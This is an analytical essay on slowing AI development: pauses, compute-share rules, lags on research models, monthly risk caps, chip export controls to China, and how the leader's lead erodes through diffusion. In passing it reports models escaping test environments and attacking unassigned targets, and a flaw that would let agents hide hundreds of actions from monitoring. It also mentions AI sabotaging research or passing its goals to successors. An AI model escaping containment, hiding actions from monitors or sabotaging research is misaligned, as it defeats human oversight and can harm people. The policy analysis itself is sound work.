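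Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument more completely in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people wanted to advance AI quickly so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's computing power, which they hoped would keep change gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, because intelligence may have threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual by human standards but too fast for other animals to adapt. Likewise, an AI that needed a large part of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter systems to run.

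If they are right, using up spare hardware early gives little protection against a fast takeoff. But their reply works best as an argument against racing. Someone could agree that racing is reckless and still worry that a badly designed pause would make takeoff faster than necessary.

### Does alignment research need near-frontier models?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that getting stronger models sooner wouldn't solve alignment. In their view, developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems care reliably about what their designers want. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment takes steps that have to follow one another, so a long period with weaker models could be more useful than a short one with stronger models. Belrose, by contrast, believes that researchers without strong models will spend the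 time on theories they can't test.

This disagreement matters more than the size of the overhang. If most useful safety research needs models close to the dangerous level, slowing down once those models exist would be better than doing so earlier. Katja Grace made this point for AI Impacts in 2022, arguing that a developer with a limited lead can delay only so long before its rivals catch up, and might do best to save that delay for when safety research is most effective. She didn't settle whether this outweighs the case for slowing down earlier.

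Some benefits of gaining time early don't depend on having strong models. Grace notes that relations between countries change often, and that public opinion can change very quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A year gained now might make a longer slowdown possible. A pause could therefore help politically even when it did little for technical research.

The models available for study have also improved a lot since Belrose wrote. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei thought a slowdown was premature in 2023 partly because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act as coherent agents. By late 2026, models had broken out of test environments and attacked targets nobody had given them. Researchers would now have plenty of bad behaviour to investigate during a pause, so by Belrose's reasoning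 it should set back alignment research less than a pause in 2023 would have.

A pause could still have drawbacks. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that some unreleased models are harder to control than earlier ones, according to Exame. New problems evidently appear as models improve, and researchers may not be able to study all of them before stronger models exist. This gives researchers a reason to want access to stronger models, though it is also a reason to delay building them.

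People who favour slowing down disagree about how much time alignment needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. It interprets Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. A long pause is worth losing a few months of takeoff if alignment needs a decade of work. But if alignment needs a year or two with models near the dangerous level, those months could be a large part of the time that matters.

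A pause on training doesn't have to stop research on the strongest existing models. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found software flaws and ways out of their closed environments that the company hadn't known about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. If safety researchers can keep running the best models during a pause, they keep much of the feedback that Belrose wants to protect, but they would lose it in a long pause that also stopped internal use of those models.

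## Do all ways of slowing AI change takeoff alike?

A pause is the simplest way to slow AI, but many proposals would let development continue under some limit. Two limits can delay advanced AI by the same amount but add the time at different stages. For example, one might add a year when systems are not much better than today's, while another might add most of that year when systems are close to the most dangerous level.

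In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project describes four rules the American government could impose. The government would start with the easiest rule and move towards ones that work better but are harder to run.

### Four rules and where they add time

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. All the extra time then comes at the capability level of the best existing model. The project regards the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away.

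Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not need to judge whether each experiment was really about safety, which is often unclear. If a company hid capability research in its safety share, its competitors could read what it discovered. The project still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute for capability research would.

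The AI Futures Project modelled these shares from the Automated Coder onward and found that constant shares add most of their time at relatively low levels of capability. It thinks most of the added time should come late in takeoff, when it expects time to be worth more.

Gan's scenario, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, helps explain the result. Gan cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which makes research about 2.5 times slower at first and stretches takeoff to 30 months. But compute keeps growing. By the end, the laboratory is a year behind schedule and has four times as much compute as it would have had at that level of capability without the cut, so its research is only about 1.3 times slower. The early part of takeoff also takes longer even without the cut, so slowing it adds more months.

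The third rule would let companies use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project predicts that progress under this rule would be faster than under minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones.

This is because using an old model slows research more when the frontier has moved further ahead of it. In Gan's scenario, a nine-month lag slows research by about 17% at the start of takeoff, when last year's model is nearly as good as the newest, and by about 77% at the end. The rule therefore has more effect if takeoff would be fast. The project hopes that people who doubt a fast takeoff might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only a little. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Amodei wants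 the law to require a shorter wait of the same kind, 60 to 90 days.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objects that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it is hard to say when training ends. The first objection is only partly right, because companies could still release new models to customers immediately and learn how the models behave in ordinary use, though not as AI researchers. The second is a serious problem for enforcement, since companies can keep adjusting a model long after its main training run.

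The last rule limits the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's plans, and the government would keep that risk below a threshold such as 1% a month. Companies could move quickly while their systems were safe, but would have to slow down or adopt safer designs as the danger rose. Most of the extra time would therefore come at high levels of capability.

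The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best of the four rules if governments ran it well. As an illustration, it supposes that the rule would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. But the rule depends on assessors whose judgements nobody can easily check. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

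A monthly limit on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the combined risk passes 40% after 17 months and reaches about 60% after 30.

The next table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how long each half of takeoff lasts in his scenario, with the halves measured on his capability scale. He set the last three rules so that each delays AI by a year, which requires a lag of 21 months instead of nine.

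| Rule | Lower half of takeoff | Upper half of takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute still growing | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| Minimum shares, 7.7% left for capability research | 26.2 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| 21-month lag on research models | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Monthly risk cap | About 17 | About 13 | 30.0 |

An analyst who records only the length of takeoff can't tell the last three rules apart. But people would have less than four months in the upper half under minimum shares and about 13 months under the cap. With the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggests, the two halves would last about 19.6 and 6.0 months.

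### Danger per month and danger per step

Whether late time is better depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, danger builds up with each month of running a model and with each step up to a more capable one, however long the step takes. In symbols:

> danger at time t = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

*F* is capability, *h* is the danger per month and *k* is the danger per unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of danger.

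A slower laboratory takes the same steps over more months. If safety research achieves nothing, the steps are just as dangerous and the extra months add danger, so slowing down makes catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points from 75%. The lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it adds time when the models in use are most dangerous.

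Slowing down helps only if people learn enough in the extra time. If the laboratory afterwards repeats the path it would have taken, an extra month lowers the total risk when:

> safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of running the current model for the month

At the start of takeoff, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. (Gan measures danger on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) Later, the current model is more dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. With the usual amount of safety research, waiting another month stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 of 18.

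If nearly all the danger comes from the steps, almost any slowdown that leaves room for safety research is worth favouring, because waiting adds little danger. But if most of the danger comes from running dangerous models, it is better to gain the extra time before those models exist, unless safety research is very productive once they do.

### Gan's comparison of the rules

Gan also compares how much each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75%. The table gives the fall in percentage points in his main scenario and under three other assumptions about safety research. A minus sign means the risk rises. Every rule uses up a year of delay except the last, which only moves compute from customers to safety research, without slowing anything.

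| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples as AI improves | Productivity grows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 | 70.9 |
| Pause, research compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| Pause, all compute serves customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Monthly risk cap | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| Lag on research models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 | 36.0 |
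| More safety research, no slowdown | 29.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 43.7 |

In the main scenario, minimum shares do far better than the monthly cap, the reverse of the AI Futures Project's ranking. Gan assumes in this scenario that safety research is no more productive with advanced models than with early ones, and that everything researchers learn early still protects later models, which makes early time very valuable. If research becomes more productive as AI improves or as compute grows, the cap does slightly better. The two rankings therefore differ largely because of their assumptions about how much safety research needs near-frontier models. Supporters and critics of an early pause disagree about the same question.

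Much of the benefit of minimum shares comes from the additional safety research. Extra research without any slowdown lowers the risk by 29.1 points, about half as much as minimum shares do. Safety research also explains the difference between the two pauses. Making companies use all their compute to serve customers is the easiest pause to enforce, but in this scenario it loses more than three quarters of the benefit. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research during a pause, but expects it to be hard to separate from capability research.

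This does not independently confirm the project's views, because Gan built his scenario on the project's judgements. He also had to assume how productive safety research is, since nobody has measured it. He chose a figure at which a one-year pause with constant compute lowers the risk to 40%, the level the project hopes to reach with a monthly cap.

But when he simulates the cap itself, the risk falls only to about 65%. The simulated laboratory spends around 17 months at the limit, and risk accumulates during that time. The laboratory responds to the cap only by slowing down and moving compute into safety research, while the AI Futures Project expects companies to also switch to safer but less efficient designs. The gap between 40% and 65% suggests that how companies comply matters at least as much as the level of the cap.

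### Starting before or during takeoff

As with a pause, which axis each of these rules moves depends on whether it starts before or after the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project notes that starting earlier adds time before that milestone but takes away some of the time after it. Its members' median dates for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They agree on slowing AI aggressively once the milestone is reached, but disagree about whether to do so now.

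The government may not be able to choose when it slows AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post estimates that a new law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule, by which time takeoff could be under way or over. Another replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. If the first reader is right, a new law would probably take effect too late to delay the Automated Coder, and an analyst who assumes that delay would probably be wrong.

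### Holding back algorithms or chips

The project's Plan A agreement would let training compute keep growing but try to slow the improvement of algorithms. Companies would have to publish their AI research, so they would gain less from discovering better methods. Some critics would instead cut the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, because they doubt that regulators could control ideas.

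Suppose either agreement lets effective compute grow 3x a year for five years, a 243-fold gain. The whole gain comes from chips under one agreement and from algorithms under the other. AI reaches the same level on the same date in both cases, so a scenario grid would put them in the same column. But the two worlds would be in very different positions if the agreement collapsed.

In the first world, developers have 243 times as many chips. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, they could do research about 16 times as fast as with the original chips. They would also have five years of software improvements left to find. The AI Futures Project's Plan A guards against this by giving each side a way to destroy the other's compute.

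In the second world, developers have no more chips than before, and building factories takes years, so takeoff might begin more slowly. But a training run that once needed 100,000 chips now needs about 400. Inspectors would struggle to find a run of that size, and many more companies and countries could afford one. Governments also can't take back the better algorithms, though they can switch off or destroy chips.

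So restricting algorithms leaves more chips available for a fast takeoff, while restricting chips leaves more actors able to start one. The example probably understates how much time chip limits would gain, because these limits would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The choice between the two policies then depends mainly on whether the agreement is more likely to end suddenly or a secret project is more likely to evade it.

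### Redirecting effort at a threshold

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The rule would have no effect for now. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers and building new applications, to making AI safer, or to strengthening society's defences against its misuse.

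A threshold lets people support the same rule while disagreeing about the future, since those who expect no acceleration also expect the rule never to apply. The evidence for acceleration is mixed so far. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests suggest its Mythos models began a steeper trend in capability, while benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown.

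Even with the rule in force, AI might improve much faster than it does today. The release of Claude Mythos brought a large jump in AI's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and the rule is meant to prevent such jumps from occurring every day. Takeoff would then be slower than with unrestricted automation but faster than current progress, so an analyst has to say which is the baseline. As in a pause, revenue from customers could also pay for more chips, which would speed up research if the government later withdrew the incentives.

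The table below gives the likely direction of each rule's effect, compared with no rule. The timelines column assumes the rule starts before the Automated Coder. The last column assumes the rule ends suddenly partway through takeoff, except for the pause, which ends before takeoff begins.

| Rule | Time until the Automated Coder | Takeoff while the rule lasts | Progress after a sudden end |
|---|---|---|---|
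| Full pause | Longer | None until the pause ends | Faster if compute kept growing, otherwise about the same |
| Constant minimum shares | Longer | Slower, mostly at lower levels | Faster |
| Lag on research models | Slightly longer | Slower, mostly at higher levels | Faster, because companies can use their newest models at once |
| Monthly risk cap | Little change while risk is low | Slower at dangerous levels, if assessors judge them correctly | Probably faster |
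| Hold back algorithms, let compute grow | Longer | Slower | Much faster |
| Hold back compute, let algorithms advance | Longer | Slower | Unknown: better algorithms, but few chips |
| Redirect resources at a threshold | Unknown: depends on the threshold | Slower than unrestricted automation, perhaps faster than today | Unknown: depends on where the resources went |

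## What do export controls change?

The United States controls chip sales to China to keep its own developers ahead. Unlike the caps and pauses discussed so far, these controls restrict some developers and leave the rest free to buy chips, so their intended effect is on polarity. They may also change timelines, but the direction isn't obvious.

### The rules and the sales in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, then loosened them in January 2026. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now consider each application separately. An exporter can send China at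 most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, and must certify that the sale won't delay any American order.

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were negligible. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation, Hopper, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

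China's government was also keeping chips out. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers but that China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

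Attributing the whole shortage to American policy would therefore overstate that policy's effect, because Beijing might still turn chips away even if Washington dropped every control. The chips in Hong Kong are also a small overhang, since Beijing could release them all at once by changing its mind, if they are still for sale.

In mid-November the United States restricted rented computing as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That is about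 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December party leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, though none was law yet. One would block sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. The others would require location tracking on exported AI chips and restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

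### How far behind does a chip shortage put a country?

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train each one. It can also run fewer experiments, which slows its progress on algorithms if the slowdown model described earlier is right. And it can serve fewer customers, which leaves it less money for the next round of chips.

The first of these effects is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that developers in both countries have equally good algorithms and that effective compute grows 15x a year, the rate used earlier for an uncapped world. If the follower has a fraction *r* of the leader's training compute, then:

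> lag in years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln 15

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Lag |
|---|---|
| One half | 3 months |
| One quarter | 6 months |
| One tenth | 10 months |
| One hundredth | 20 months |

Having a tenth of the leader's chips puts a country less than a year behind, because both countries are progressing so fast. The lag stays constant if both countries' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the follower's grows 3x, the lag widens by a little over two months every year.

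So it matters whether a control holds the restricted country to a fixed share of the leader's compute or to a slower rate of growth. The January rule sets a fixed performance ceiling, which becomes stricter relative to the frontier as new chips come out. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Donald Trump has suggested a looser approach, in which Blackwells could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Repeating this for each generation would keep the lag in chip quality roughly constant.

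### How Chinese developers make up the difference

Smuggling is the oldest way around export controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a case study of the Chinese company Tencent, used clues in published code to identify the chips its researchers had trained on, some of which were controlled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Neither source gives the number of chips, so it is hard to say how much smuggling offsets the shortage.

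Renting has probably given Chinese companies more computing capacity than licensed sales have. It was largely legal until November, because American officials had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed Hopper sales ran at less than $10 billion a year even in their best quarter. The comparison is rough, because the forecast presumably includes chips that Chinese companies would never have used.

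The rule won't close this channel completely. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so 12 million TPP allows 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, it could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10^24 operations, in five months without anyone needing a licence. That is far too slow for a frontier model but plenty for experiments. A company can also divide experiments among several unlinked data centres, because the rule adds up capacity only across linked ones.

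The licence requirement does cover one obvious workaround. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre also needs a licence to train a model itself and supply it to a Chinese company. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences.

Domestic chips are the slower substitute. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), Chinese analysts argue that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the work of running models, and that the halt in Hopper shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in this conclusion, but one of its own experts says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck. He also expects the best Chinese models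 to trail the best American ones for some time because large training clusters cost so much. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, raised its capacity by about 10% in a year, but that figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

Chinese developers can also try to reduce the number of chips they need. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier American rules. This is the standard example of ingenuity under constraint, but DeepSeek was still using American chips that the rules then allowed. Its success doesn't show what it could have done without those chips, or with ten times as many.

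Finally, followers can copy leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, and they give restricted developers more reason to use it. Global Times, citing CNBC, reports that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to chips, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. If so, part of any wider gap would be due to the limits on distillation rather than to export controls.

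### What happens to the chips China doesn't get?

If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, any chip it doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia's finance chief said in November that demand for its newest chips was so far ahead of supply that the rule on rented computing would not reduce total revenue. The controls therefore redistribute the world's compute more than they reduce it, and American companies are among the most likely buyers.

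Suppose American developers have 80 chips and Chinese developers have 20, and controls move ten chips from China to the United States. By the formula above, the American developers gain about two weeks and the Chinese developers lose about three months, so the lag grows from 6.1 months to 9.7. Ten chips are half of the Chinese developers' stock but an eighth of the American developers', so the controls affect polarity much more than they bring forward the date at which anyone reaches the frontier. The example ignores the extra experiments that American companies could run, which would bring that date forward somewhat more.

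Lost sales could eventually have the opposite effect. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) uses an economic model to estimate that a complete break with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year, and argues that they would then have less to spend on research. A complete break is a hypothetical extreme, and lost sales matter less while other customers are queuing for the same products. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a study that found no impact of the recent controls on innovation.

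### What can the evidence show about cause?

Even China's share of the world's AI compute is uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a database of large AI systems that covers only 10 to 20% of Chinese computing performance. Suppose a database with that coverage of China records 10 units of compute there and 90 in the United States, and captures half of the American total. China's real share would then be between 22% and 36%, rather than the recorded 10%. A count by location also leaves out any compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

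The gap between models is easier to observe than the gap in chips, but harder to connect to the controls. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind. The simple formula gives that lag for a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, but a follower with a tenth of the compute could be equally far behind if it made up the rest by copying. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese companies would be if they had been free to buy chips throughout, so nobody can tell from the size of the lag how much the controls contributed.

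Comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar problem. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cite a Stanford finding that the performance gap between open-weight and closed models fell from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this gap is between open and closed models, not between countries. A gap in test scores is also hard to convert into months.

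Jin and colleagues looked for the effect of the controls by counting how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub made their own copies of projects related to language models, before and after major American policy announcements. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China, or about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute.

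The comparison with American projects removes trends that affected both countries equally, such as the excitement over ChatGPT, which came out less than two months after the first controls. But it can't remove trends specific to China, where the government was already promoting open-source software. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused the shift.

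Economists have stronger evidence about cause, but for an older policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, study a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. They compare Chinese firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported goods narrowly left off the list. The affected firms imported much less of what they had lost access to, and then:

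- spent 49.1% more on research and development
- filed 41.3% more patents
- employed 30.4% more active inventors

The comparison goods only just escaped the restrictions, so the two groups of firms were probably similar, and these figures can reasonably be read as effects of the rule. But an increase in research doesn't mean that the firms ended up better off. A firm that has to reinvent a component it used to buy will spend more and patent more, and may still be behind where it would have been without the rule. The goods in the 2007 rule were also probably much easier to replace than the most complex chips.

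More recent sanctions, by contrast, don't seem to have increased research spending by the companies they target. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched Chinese companies on the Entity List, whose suppliers need American permission to sell to them, with similar companies not on it, and found no increase in data from 2015 to 2022. But American officials don't choose companies at random, and matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. The data also end just as the chip controls begin.

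*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls have produced no durable lead. It cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents, and infers that the controls made them more competitive. But companies struggling to replace what they had lost would also spend more on research and file more patents, so better products would be more convincing evidence.

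### Do controls slow the race or intensify it?

Supporters of export controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. If the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, American developers would lose first place by slowing down for more than six months, but a one-year lead would let them slow down for longer. By this argument, controls make a domestic slowdown possible without an agreement with China.

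Critics reply that controls signal to China that it is in a race and push it to build a chip industry that the United States can't influence. The Business Times calls this the strongest surviving argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. An independent Chinese industry would also weaken any later agreement that relied on American tracking of American chips.

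But China might have built that industry anyway. Its government adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the chip controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the United States never restricted the equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. CSIS attributes China's slower progress in chipmaking tools mainly to their far greater complexity. The controls' effect is only the urgency and customers they may have added.

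The diplomatic evidence is mixed too. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the restrictions went against understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet the two leaders met days later and agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations, and CNA found no mention of chips in China's account of the meeting. The controls evidently didn't end talks, but it is much harder to tell whether they made an agreement on AI less likely.

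### Spending a lead on caution or on speed

The effect on timelines depends on what the leader does with its advantage. In the example with 100 chips, suppose that without controls the United States would reach some dangerous level of capability in month 60 and China in month 66.1. With controls, the dates are 59.5 and 69.2. The leader can then use any part of its lead to slow down and still arrive first or level:

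> change in arrival date = share of lead spent on caution × 3.6 months − 0.5 months

The 3.6 months are the increase in the lead, and the 0.5 months are the time that American developers gain from the extra chips.

| Share of lead spent on caution | Arrival without controls | Arrival with controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 60.0 | Month 59.5 |
| Half | Month 63.1 | Month 64.4 |
| All | Month 66.1 | Month 69.2 |

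If export controls don't change the leader's behaviour, they delay the first arrival of dangerous AI when the leader spends more than about a seventh of its lead on caution. But the controls might change its behaviour, and this could matter more than the direct effect of restricting chips. If a leader that would have spent half its lead on caution decides that the race is worth winning, dangerous AI arrives in month 59.5 instead of 63.1. If a leader that would have raced relaxes and spends half its lead on caution, dangerous AI arrives in month 64.4 instead of 60.

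A national lead also doesn't protect a company from its domestic rivals if it slows down alone. American frontier companies are only a few months apart, so one that slows down for six months may stay ahead of China but fall behind at home. Unless a law or an agreement slows all of them, competition within the United States could prevent any of the lead from being used to slow down. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will accept delays of days or weeks, but those pauses had other causes, and there is no evidence that export controls made them longer.

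### Export controls on a grid of timelines and polarity

Suppose the world starts in the cell for short timelines with the United States and China close together. The table lists the cells that export controls might move it to.

| Possible movement | What would have to happen | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, wider American lead | Substitutes make up only part of the chip shortage | Direction plausible and supported by the role of compute; size unknown |
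| No lasting movement | Renting, smuggling, better algorithms and copying make up the rest | Each route exists; nobody has shown that together they are enough |
| Slightly shorter timelines, wider American lead | American companies buy the extra chips and use them for research | Nvidia's backlog supports the first step; the speed-up is conjecture |
| Longer timelines, American lead | American developers jointly spend the lead on caution | Conjecture |
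| Close rivals again, or a Chinese lead | China's own chip industry catches up | Greater effort is documented for some earlier controls; success is conjecture |
| Close rivals with no agreement to slow down | Controls destroy the trust that an agreement needs | Conjecture, with protests and continued talks pointing in different directions |

More than one of these changes can also happen. If the United States used its lead for a long slowdown, Chinese chipmakers would have those years to catch up, and Forethought thinks China is more likely to lead if AI research becomes fully automated later. Analysts should therefore record which country leads when advanced AI arrives, since it may not be the one that led when the controls began.

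## Do pauses and coordination between labs leave one leader or several?

Export controls hold back followers, but most limits on training restrict the leaders first. AI Impacts points out that a cap on training compute can eliminate the top laboratories' lead, leaving more laboratories close together. A cap in only one country also helps laboratories elsewhere.

Suppose that three companies have 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 chips, and a cap limits each training run to what 10,000 chips can do. All three can now train equally large models, so the largest company keeps only its advantage in algorithms, data and staff. If the cap ends suddenly, that company can do a training run ten times as large as the smallest company's. With effective compute growing 15x a year, as assumed earlier, that is a lead of about ten months. The companies may not return to their original order, because the one that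 bought the most chips during the cap will be able to scale up fastest.

A company that pauses alone loses little of its lead if it can catch up quickly afterwards. If it can't, it loses up to a month of lead for every month it waits.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The follower doesn't keep moving at full speed if much of its progress comes from copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country with two sources of progress:

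> follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap between them, so its effect weakens as the follower gets closer and stops when the follower catches up.

Gan calibrates the model to two estimates by the AI Futures Project, which thinks China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A follower that kept its usual speed would close a six-month lag in six months. If it needs 12 months, it must slow down a lot as the gap closes, which implies that most of its usual progress came from the leader. In the calibrated model, diffusion from the leader initially supplies about 81% of the follower's progress.

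Nobody has measured that share. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, it is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if the lag is eight. The simple version also gives a formula for catching up with a halted leader:

> catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9 and that diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month. The next table uses these values to show what happens in the first year if the leader slows down. It measures all progress in months at the leader's normal speed.

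| Leader's speed | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Half | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Halted | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The table supports this, since an American halt sets the follower back half a year. But it sets the leader back a full year, which eliminates its lead.

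If the leader stays at half speed, the follower eventually slows to half speed too, and the lead settles at about 2.2 months of normal progress. The leader could then halt for only 6.8 months, instead of 12, before losing first place. A long, mild slowdown therefore leaves the leader less time for a full stop later.

Better security could help the leader keep its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so racing ahead might just give China more capable models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI is superhuman. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for chip restrictions, lengthens it only to 13.3.

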